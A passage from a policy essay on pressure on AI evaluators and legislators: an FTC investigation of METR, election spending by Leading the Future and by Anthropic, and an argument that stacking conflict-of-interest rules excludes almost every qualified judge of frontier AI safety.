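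Many AI researchers in the US are foreign citizens, so an evaluator's staff could face the same threat if officials decided that criticising American models harmed American interests. Nobody has used the policy that way. The FTC's investigation of METR is the closest thing to official pressure on an AI evaluator so far. The agency hasn't said publicly what it suspects METR of, so we can't yet tell whether the investigation is fair.

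### Money in elections

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence which legislators will judge them. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier AI.

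The fund's leaders said that a patchwork of state laws like Bores's would slow American companies and help China, which is an argument about the law that voters can judge. But an affiliate's advertisements attacked Bores over his past job at Palantir and that company's work for the immigration authorities. Bores says he left because of that work. One of the fund's backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir, so it is hard to believe that the fund would have raised this objection against a candidate who opposed AI regulation.

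Anthropic has spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation raises the same worry, even though many people who dislike Leading the Future approve of it. A legislator who owes a seat partly to Anthropic's money may be slower to subpoena the company.

Election spending is still different from a visa ban, because voters are entitled to remove a legislator for any reason and Americans have a constitutional right to pay for arguments about whom to elect. A fund of this size can't defeat every legislator who takes an interest in AI. The danger is that if it is seen to end one career, dozens of other legislators may decide to work on something else.

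### When no expert is pure enough

Objections to conflicts of interest can each be fair but together unfairly exclude almost every qualified judge. Suppose 200 people are able to assess a frontier developer's safety evidence. Excluding anyone who has worked for a developer might leave 100. Excluding anyone who has accepted a developer's grants or free use of its models might leave 50, and excluding anyone who has taken money from donors worried about AI might leave 25. If 20 of those 25 have taken a public position on AI risk, excluding them too would leave five, and a determined critic could probably find something wrong with each of them.

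Each of these rules has a reasonable purpose, and the numbers would be less severe if the same people broke several rules at once. But when the Royal Society mathematicians excluded anyone with industry ties, they lost Terence Tao's signature. A similar rule for technical evaluators would exclude many of the people who know a company's weak points.

How strictly judges must avoid conflicts of interest should depend on their job. Someone who decides whether a model may be released should have no financial stake in the developer or its rivals, but someone who only explains the evidence can have more ties if readers know about them. A team can also manage a conflict that an individual can't, as METR did when a colleague checked the work of a member who had received a job offer from Anthropic. The Yellow Book's test of independence in appearance is useful because a reasonable outsider would distinguish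 a grant received ten years ago from shares held today.

It also helps to ask critics which judge they would accept. Bak-Coleman can point to a specific fix, a rule requiring evaluators to disclose recent industry jobs. A critic who rejects evaluators for needing access, academics for their grants, officials for their politics and campaigners for their opinions leaves only the company to judge itself. The company has a larger financial stake in the verdict than any of them.
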